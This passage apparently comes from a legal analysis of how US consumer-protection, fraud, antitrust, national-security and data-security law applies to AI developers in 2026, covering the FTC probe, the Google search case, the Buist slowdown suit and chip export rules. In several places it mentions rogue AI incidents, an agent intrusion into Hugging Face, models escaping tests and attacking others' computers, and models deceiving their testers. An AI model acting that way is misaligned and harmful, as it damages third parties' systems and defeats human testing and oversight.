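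The FTC's own lawyers can ask a federal court for an injunction, but the agency normally has to offer a case to the Attorney General before suing for civil penalties. If the Justice Department does not act within 45 days, the FTC can file the suit itself. The FTC has no criminal powers, so it must refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

Facebook went through both steps. It accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012. In 2019 the department sued on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Facebook had broken the order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

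### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It did so a day after AI companies signed the Accord. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents emerged.

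On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations. These include METR, the institute that studied the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

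FTC lawyers can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. The incidents themselves may not fit easily into consumer law, because the victims included Hugging Face and government websites, which were not relying on OpenAI's advertising. The FTC would have a simpler case against a company that advertised a product as secure while hiding known problems.

ABC News noted that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, as Bot Mutiny reported. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to be under an earlier FTC order. Unless the FTC finds that one of them broke a specific rule or statute, the more likely result is an order restricting what the company says or does. These orders often last 20 years, and the FTC could seek penalties if the company broke its order.

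### When a developer breaks its own safety policy

The largest developers publish safety policies that describe how they will test models and which dangers would make them delay a release. Breaking such a policy may be fraud, deception or neither, depending on what the company said and who relied on it.

A company that says "We tested this model for its ability to help make biological weapons" is making a factual claim, and it is lying if it knows that nobody ran the test. Courts are more tolerant of vague boasts, such as "we take safety seriously", which they call puffery. A claim that a product works is usually more specific. In a civil fraud case in 2026, Delaware's top business judge declined to treat claims about a functioning AI product as puffery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

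Wire fraud covers false promises as well as false statements, as Willkie's *Alternative Basis of Criminal Liability* notes. But a promise such as "We will test every model before release" is fraudulent only if the company did not mean to keep it when it made it. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a penalty of about $1.27 billion in a case against the mortgage lender Countrywide. The government had shown that Countrywide knowingly sold worse loans than its contracts promised, but had not proved that it intended to do so when it signed the contracts.

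A developer that sincerely adopts a policy in January and abandons it in June to keep up with a rival has probably not committed fraud. The case would be different if managers had written in January that they would never follow the policy, or if the company had secretly dropped it in June and kept citing it to win customers.

Investors may find it hard to sue a company for breaking its own policy. Mark Hurd, Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, promoted the company's ethics code and then resigned after violating it. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a shareholder suit over this, largely because an ethics code expresses aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone will obey it. A safety policy with precise tests and thresholds is less aspirational, so a court might treat it differently.

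Investors have a better case when a company hides something that has already happened. Google discovered in 2018 that a software bug had exposed users' data, but its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue. A developer could face a similar claim if it warned investors that its models might escape a test when it knew that one already had.

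When a company breaks a promise to users, the FTC does not have to prove that the company made it in bad faith. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could treat broken safety promises the same way. It would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A hospital choosing a model might study the developer's safety policy, but most people who use a chatbot have probably never read one. Many developers also reserve the right to change their policies, which makes them harder to enforce.

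Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how difficult such a case could be. In 2024 Google signed international commitments that included public reporting on its models' capabilities and risks. It released the model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later, and a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its pledge. Google said it was honoring its commitments. Even if the critics were right, a delay does not show that Google was insincere in 2024, and few customers are likely to have chosen the model because they expected a prompt report. That makes fraud very unlikely and deception hard to prove.

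### Companies that promise little

A developer can avoid much of this liability by saying less. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, silence about an important fact can be wire fraud only if the defendant had a duty to disclose it. The Supreme Court took a similar view of investors' suits in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), holding that pure silence does not violate the main part of Rule 10b-5, although a half-truth can. A company that publishes no safety policy cannot be accused of breaking one, though listed companies must disclose certain risks to investors.

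Disclosing risks can also protect a company. If a developer warns that its agents may escape from tests and attack other people's computers, a later attack does not make the warning false. Unfairness law is the main exception, because a warning to customers does not help strangers whose computers the agents enter. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and courts have not settled how this law applies to AI agents.

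A careful company may therefore run more legal risk than a careless one, because its detailed public commitments give prosecutors, shareholders and the FTC more statements to check. State law reduces the advantage of saying little, since California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and a group of states sued OpenAI in October over its claims about chatbot safety.

A federal agency could also refuse to buy a model unless the developer promised in writing to keep logs, limit what its AI agents can do and report incidents. If the developer then lied about keeping these promises, the False Claims Act would apply. This gives an agency some influence over the models it buys, but it does little for people harmed by a model the government never bought.

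## Antitrust law and AI developers

Antitrust law protects competition between companies, and a developer can break it even if it is honest with its customers and investors. It may also limit how far developers can cooperate on safety. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers publicly backed a proposal to improve AI models more slowly, and within a week four of their customers had sued.

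### Agreements among rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must first prove that the companies made an agreement. If two developers raise their subscription prices in the same week, they may only have been watching each other's prices, which is lawful.

Some agreements between companies, including those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, are illegal *per se*, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that it also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can try to show that the companies could have achieved the same benefit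 in a less harmful way.

Violating section 1 is both a crime and a civil wrong, though the department normally prosecutes only *per se* violations. An executive faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The company's maximum fine is $100 million or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is higher. Executives who fixed the price of chatbot subscriptions would therefore face a far greater risk of prison than executives whose model accidentally broke into someone else's servers.

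Customers can sue too. If they win, they receive treble damages, or three times what they lost.

### Monopolization

A company may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, it becomes liable if it gains or keeps monopoly power by shutting out rivals instead of competing on the merits.

The court first defines the market by asking which products customers would switch to if the price rose. It then decides whether the company has the power to control prices or exclude competitors, which judges often infer from a large and lasting market share. The plaintiff must also prove that the company's conduct harmed competition, and the company can respond with a business reason for it. Attempted monopolization is also illegal, but only if the company intended to monopolize the market and came dangerously close to doing so.

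A case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act would be difficult to bring against any developer of general-purpose models today, because several companies sell models of similar quality and many customers can switch between them. Section 2 is more likely to matter for companies that control something developers need, such as advanced chips, cloud computing or a default position on people's phones.

### Merger review

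Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans buying a company's stock or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" lets the government act on a prediction, which makes merger review one of the department's few preventive powers.

In 2026, companies may have to notify the department and the FTC before completing a deal worth $133.9 million or more. For deals of up to $535.5 million, the requirement depends partly on the size of the companies. Above that, it generally applies regardless of their size. After notifying the agencies, the companies must wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If the agency reviewing the deal wants more evidence, it issues a "second request", and the companies usually have to wait another 30 days after both have supplied the evidence. Companies that close a deal too early can face penalties of more than $50,000 a day.

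When the department asks a judge to block a merger, it often begins by measuring how concentrated the market would become, usually by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. Suppose five developers have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The sum is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. If the two smallest merge, their combined share of 25% contributes 625 instead of 325, so the total rises by 300 to 2,550. The department and the Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, under 2023 guidelines that the Trump administration kept when it took office. The companies can rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that new competitors are about to enter.

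### How the department and the FTC divide AI companies

To avoid investigating the same conduct twice, the department and the FTC agree informally on which of them will take each matter, usually the one that knows the industry better.

In June 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly agreed that the department would lead antitrust investigations of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and the FTC would lead those of Microsoft and OpenAI. The department also handles Google, which it has been suing since 2020. The FTC studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and published a staff report in January 2025.

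The division is not strict. The FTC, not the Justice Department, sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the $40 billion deal two months later. An AI company therefore cannot be sure which agency will review its next deal.

Gail Slater, who headed the department's Antitrust Division from March 2025, left in February 2026. In June, Associate Attorney General Woodward took over direct oversight of the division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Because Woodward also helps lead the SI Task Force, one official now has considerable influence over both the department's AI cases and its view of cooperation among AI developers.

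### The Google search case

The department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google handled about 90% of American web searches. It paid Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers, spending $26.3 billion in 2021.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken section 2 of the Sherman Act by maintaining monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google's contracts had kept rivals from reaching users, which left them with less data to improve their search engines.

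AI became central to the Google search case when the parties argued over the remedy. In November 2024 the department asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help Google. In March 2025 the department dropped its demand that Google sell the AI stakes and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. It still wanted Google to sell Chrome, and it wanted the limits on Google's contracts to cover Gemini, Google's AI model and assistant.

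Testimony at the remedies trial showed why Gemini mattered. A Google executive said the company had begun paying Samsung to install the Gemini app on its phones. An OpenAI executive said Google had refused to give OpenAI access to its search results, which would have helped ChatGPT answer questions about current events.

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition. The order bars Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. A phone maker can therefore take Google's money for installing Gemini and install ChatGPT too. Google must also give qualified competitors some data from its search index and some on how people use its search engine. An AI developer that wants to compete with Google's search engine could qualify.

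The order lasts six years. It does not require Google to share Gemini's weights and does not affect Google's stake in Anthropic. In December 2025 Mehta added a one-year limit on Google's contracts for default placement, so that rivals can bid regularly.

Slater said the ruling would stop Google from using "the same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI, The Dallas Express reported. That fairly describes the ban on exclusive contracts, but the data sharing could be worth more to AI companies, because a chatbot that searches the web needs a good index and few companies can afford to build one.

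Google appealed in January 2026, and the department and the states cross-appealed in February. The appeals court can therefore consider both whether Google broke the law and whether Mehta's remedy was too weak.

The case took almost five years to produce an order, and the AI industry emerged in that time. David Lawrence, the Antitrust Division's policy director, conceded that enforcers "probably waited too long" during the previous phase of the internet (MLex, 2026). The department was lucky that the remedy was not yet final, because Mehta could still write an order that covered AI.

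### Licenses and hirings

Several large AI deals have resembled acquisitions but were structured as licensing and hiring agreements. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to Character.AI, a chatbot start-up. Google received a non-exclusive license to the start-up's technology and hired both founders and some of their researchers. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a similar deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, for a reported $20 billion or so, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Groq's founder and other leaders moved to Nvidia, and Groq kept operating under a new chief executive.

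A company that licenses an AI developer's technology and hires its staff may not have to make a merger filing. An exclusive license can count as an acquisition of assets, but a non-exclusive one normally does not, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Hiring people does not count either. Companies can also avoid a filing by buying non-voting shares. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive.

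A deal can violate section 7 of the Clayton Act even if the companies did not have to notify the agencies, and the department can investigate a deal of any size, even after it closes. The filing rules let the agencies disregard any device that companies use to avoid notifying them. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the department was examining whether Google had structured its deal with Character.AI to escape review. FTC chairman Ferguson said in January 2026 that his agency would also look at such hiring deals.

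It is less clear whether section 7 covers deals that take a start-up's technology and the people who know how to develop it. In 1960 a federal judge in New York treated an exclusive license to distribute films to television stations as an acquisition of assets, and a court could extend that reasoning to these deals. In 2024 Britain's competition authority similarly decided, under British law, that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, was a merger, although it then cleared it.

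The buyer also has good arguments. Engineers are free to change jobs, and a start-up that grants a non-exclusive license can still offer its technology to the buyer's rivals. The department's case would be strongest if the start-up had been a serious competitor and the deal left it without the staff or money to remain one.

Even then, the deal would be hard to undo, because a judge cannot order engineers to return to their old employer the way a judge can order a company to sell a factory. The judge might instead make the buyer license the technology to others or forbid further deals of this kind. The department would therefore do better to challenge such a deal before the staff move, but without a filing it may not learn of the deal until it is publicly announced.

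### The alleged slowdown agreement

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for limits on the pace of AI progress and for coordination across the industry. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI unit, SpaceXAI, replied that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also responded favorably that day.

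Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under section 1 (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want treble damages for a proposed class of subscribers and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

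The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements and cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

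Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk.

These remarks are weaker evidence than they may appear. An executive who says that a conversation would need a waiver may be explaining why it has not happened yet. Altman's full sentence, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, was about starting "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean joint work on safety without any promise to slow down. But the plaintiffs also allege that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. If internal documents show the companies agreeing on a pace, the case will become much stronger.

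The plaintiffs also have trouble showing harm. They argue that subscribers pay for continued improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden price increase. Levine notes that the plaintiffs concede the effect has not yet reached any product, because models take months to develop. They can still seek an injunction against a threatened loss, but damages are hard to calculate for a model that nobody has built.

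The defendants had until mid-October to respond, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December 2026. In a separate suit, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had weakened OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A California federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That suit involved a different theory, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how *Buist* will be decided.

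### The government's position

The department is not a party to *Buist* and does not appear to have taken a public position on it. It could take one by filing a statement of interest, as it sometimes does in private antitrust cases.

Officials have been cautious about cooperation between AI developers and hostile to a broad antitrust exemption. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said the department wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). After the companies began asking for protection, an unnamed senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

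Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support one.

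### How a court would judge a slowdown

Suppose four developers agreed to improve their models more slowly. The plaintiffs would ask the judge to treat the agreement as a *per se* violation, since an agreement among rivals to limit output is usually illegal whatever the reason. The companies would reply that courts have little experience with agreements about AI safety and should use the rule of reason.

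The companies would struggle even under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs could easily argue that customers lose when the leading developers all hold back better products. The companies would then need to show that holding back benefits competition, and preventing a disaster may not count as such a benefit.

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The department sued, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and careless work that could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

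The argument for pacing AI comes close to assuming that competition itself is unreasonable, and the Supreme Court rejected defenses based on that assumption in *Professional Engineers*. Supporters of pacing say that competition pushes each company to move faster than is safe, so the companies must limit that competition together. A judge who applied *Professional Engineers* strictly would reject this argument, however good the evidence of danger.

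The companies could instead argue that banks and hospitals might buy more AI if they trusted it, so a common safety standard could enlarge the market and give companies a new way to compete. This argument would work best for a standard that each company can meet at its own speed. It would be much weaker for a fixed limit on progress, because the plaintiffs could say that testing and public reporting would earn the same trust with less harm to competition.

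Companies have also used cooperation on a public danger to avoid dealing with it. In 1969 the department sued the main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used an agreement to work together on pollution controls to delay those controls. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to restrain one another's work. An agreement among AI developers might slow dangerous research, but it might also let a company avoid spending money on better safeguards than its rivals have.

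Companies can jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown on the whole industry with little antitrust risk, because the Sherman Act does not apply to genuine lobbying. According to Huamani, the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to such lobbying, or to any company that slows down on its own.

### Lawful cooperation on safety

Most joint safety work involves no promise to slow down. The table gives a rough idea of how a court might treat some common measures.

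| Measure | Effect on competition | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Telling rivals about a new jailbreak or a security flaw | Little, if companies leave out prices and product plans | Probably lawful |
| Writing a common safety test for voluntary use | Little, if smaller developers can take part | Probably lawful |
| Agreeing not to release a model until it passes a common test | May delay products or exclude rivals | Uncertain; depends on the test and who controls it |
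| Agreeing on release dates or a maximum pace of improvement | Directly limits competition | Probably unlawful |

Courts examine private safety standards closely because companies can abuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards group's annual meeting with new members to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire code. The Supreme Court let a maker of plastic pipe sue. An AI safety test would be easier to defend if independent experts wrote it and published their evidence, and harder to defend if the largest developers made it so expensive that only they could pass.

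In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller points to several existing legal routes. Two of the most useful are business review letters and the research joint-venture statute.

### Business review letters

A company that is unsure about a plan can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. The company must describe the plan in full and provide the documents the division asks for. The division then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, or declines to answer, and publishes its reply. The process covers only future conduct, so companies cannot use it to clear something they are already doing.

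In 2014 the department said it did not intend to challenge a platform on which companies would share technical details about cyberattacks, but not prices or business plans. This is a close precedent for sharing information about AI safety. AI developers could ask the department for a similar statement about sharing information on jailbreaks, escapes from test environments or signs that a model was deceiving its testers.

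A letter gives limited protection. The department can revise its position if the facts or its policy change, and the letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The subscribers in *Buist* could have sued even if the companies had obtained a letter.

The "narrow waiver" that Amodei wanted would probably need an act of Congress. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorized it. Signing the Accord with the president does not protect AI companies from antitrust suits either.

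### The research joint-venture statute

Companies get firmer protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended to joint production and some standards bodies. A court must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason and cannot condemn it *per se*. If the companies notify the department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who later wins receives actual rather than treble damages.

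Suppose that ten million people pay $20 a month for a service and a court finds that an unlawful agreement made it worth only $18. Over a year they lose $2 × 12 × 10 million, or $240 million. Ordinary antitrust law would triple that to $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. For conduct covered by the notification, damages would stay at $240 million.

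Developers could use the statute for a joint laboratory that studies how to contain AI agents or detect deception. The statute would not protect a rule requiring the laboratory's members to pause training larger models, because it excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research or the sale of its own products.

### The debate over guidance

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published antitrust experts' answers on whether agreements to slow AI need special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several mentioned business review letters, and one stressed that the replies would have to be prompt. Another warned that weighing safety against competition might be unlawful under *Professional Engineers* and was beyond the agencies' expertise.

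The agencies have made the uncertainty worse. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new guidance. A short statement on AI safety would be useful even if it covered only the easy cases, because lawyers who are unsure what the law allows will tell engineers to avoid even some conduct that is lawful.

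### Concentrated power and the risk of a race

Supporters of strong enforcement worry that a few companies will control a technology on which everyone else depends. PYMNTS reported that Slater compared large language models to the early combustion engine and argued that such inventions transform an economy only if smaller companies can reach the market. Slater also praised open models because start-ups can build on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). Competition also lets customers switch if a developer becomes careless. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

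The opposing worry is that competition itself is dangerous. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If each company would slow down only when its rivals did, a ban on agreeing to slow down keeps them all from doing so. Antitrust remedies can also add competitors. An order that gives AI developers Google's search data helps them compete with Google without making them more careful.

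Politics can increase the deterrent effect. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the first Trump administration wanted. It closed the investigation a few months later without bringing a case. AI companies might reasonably fear similar treatment if they agreed on limits that the White House disliked.

There is little evidence that antitrust law blocks ordinary safety work. According to Lehane, three of the largest developers were already working together in the summer of 2026 without an exemption. Companies can share test methods, report dangers and delay their own models, but they probably cannot bind one another to a slower pace, which is the measure the racing argument most strongly supports. If such a limit is needed, a law that applies to every developer would be better than a private agreement, because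 no developer could opt out and the companies could not quietly write it to suit themselves.

The department's antitrust lawyers are also poorly equipped to decide whether a limit is needed. They can judge whether a merger would raise prices, but they have no legal standard for deciding whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon. If a careful developer wants to buy a careless close competitor and improve its safeguards, the department may have to oppose the deal. If the careless developer stays independent and wins customers with a cheaper, more dangerous model, section 7 does not cover the model and section 2 does not make it unlawful to sell.

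## National security law: exports, data, trade secrets and investment

National security officials, unlike antitrust lawyers, can act because a technology is dangerous. But nearly all their powers apply only when a foreign country, company or person is involved. Some restrict what AI developers may do, while others protect developers from thieves and foreign rivals.

| Tool | Who writes the rules | The department's part | Longest prison term | Effect on AI developers |
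|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce | Prosecutes willful violations | 20 years | Limit where they can put chips, but hold back Chinese rivals |
| Data Security Program | The department | Writes the rules, grants licenses and punishes violations | 20 years | Constrains them |
| Trade secret law | Congress | Prosecutes thieves | 10 years, or 15 if the theft is meant to help a foreign government | Protects them |
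| Foreign investment review | Congress and the Treasury | Sits on the committee and monitors its conditions | None; civil penalties | Limits who can fund them, but keeps out hostile owners |
| Emergency economic powers | The president | Prosecutes willful violations and defends orders in court | 20 years | Depends on the order |

### Export controls on chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, can fine a company that ships chips without a license even if the company made an honest mistake. It can also take away the company's right to export.

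To convict someone of an illegal export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which in practice means knowing that the export was unlawful. Each violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) that the department treats willful violations as serious national security crimes rather than technical lapses.

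The firm was writing about Operation Gatekeeper, which the department announced on 8 December 2025. Prosecutors say a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company had pleaded guilty in October, after receiving more than $50 million from China. According to The Standard's *US Justice Department accuses two Chinese men*, prosecutors allege that another defendant agreed to have the people inspecting the goods conceal that the shipment was going to China, and led discussions about a cover story to get detained equipment released. Such evidence helps to prove willfulness because a lawful exporter does not normally need a cover story.

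The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Investigators from Commerce, Homeland Security and the FBI worked on the case. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* lists two prosecutors from the US attorney's office in southern Texas and two from the National Security Division.

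On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales of H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* (2025). In January 2026 Commerce began reviewing license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that exporters must meet strict conditions, including independent testing in the United States. The new policy is no defense for someone who shipped chips without a license, but it makes it harder for prosecutors to argue at sentencing that H200s in China are a grave threat.

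Prosecutors have brought other, similar cases. They charged four people living in the United States with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two other men with conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China, according to the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

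None of these cases is against a company that trains advanced models. American developers mostly benefit from chip controls, which make it harder for their Chinese rivals to get computing power. The controls restrict American developers mainly when they want to put chips in data centers abroad.

### Remote access to chips

A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet instead of importing them. For example, a developer in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips rented from a Malaysian company's data center, and the chips would never enter China.

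Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or several other countries. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

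Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked data centers. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

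The department can prosecute willful violations of the new rule, but cases about earlier rentals would be much harder. In May 2026 Commerce reminded exporters that they had needed a license since 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but in the Malaysian example the chips went to a Malaysian company. Morrison Foerster says Commerce made "contestable" claims in the new rule about whether past remote-access arrangements were legal. If lawyers reasonably disagreed about what the law required, prosecutors would struggle to prove that an operator knowingly broke it.

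The license requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States, whatever their owner uses them for.

### Model weights

No export rule now specifically covers AI model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule containing this control, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control.

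Broader export rules would probably still require a developer to get a license before sending private weights to anyone on Commerce's Entity List of restricted foreign organizations. The list includes Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, according to a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026). But export rules generally exclude technology that its owner has published. A developer could therefore post a model's weights online, where Zhipu could download them, even though it would probably need a license to send them to Zhipu privately.

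### The Data Security Program

The department regulates how companies give foreigners access to Americans' personal data. In 2024 President Biden ordered the Attorney General to write the rules, and most of them took effect in April 2025. They make up the Data Security Program (28 CFR Part 202), which the National Security Division runs.

The program aims to stop China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from obtaining sensitive data. It also applies to "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries, companies at least half-owned by those countries or by other covered persons, and individuals who mainly live there. For most kinds of data, the rules apply only if the data concern more than a set number of Americans within 12 months.

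| Type of data | Rules apply above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name and a device number | 100,000 people |

The rules still apply if names are removed or the data is encrypted. They also cover any amount of certain data about government staff and sites.

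The program bars companies from selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person, and from giving a covered person access to bulk genetic data in any covered transaction. A company may hire a covered person as a vendor or employee, or accept one as an investor, only if it follows security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It must also arrange annual audits and keep records for ten years. The rules exempt some transactions, including many that are part of ordinary financial services.

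In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. The department can seek a civil penalty if the company knew, or should have known, what it was doing. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. No prominent case under the program appears to be public yet, so companies have little evidence of how strictly the department will apply it.

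The department can also license transactions that the rules would otherwise forbid, and it answers companies that ask in advance whether a plan is lawful. An AI regulator would need these powers, and the program shows that the department can run such a system when it has the authority. But the program governs who gets Americans' data and sets no standard for how a model trained on that data should behave.

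### Sharing training data with a foreign vendor

Suppose an AI developer has 60,000 chatbot conversations, each with a different American describing their illness. It wants a vendor to label the chatbot's answers as helpful or harmful so that it can train a new model on them. Even though the developer has removed the users' names, the conversations count as bulk health data because they concern more than 10,000 people.

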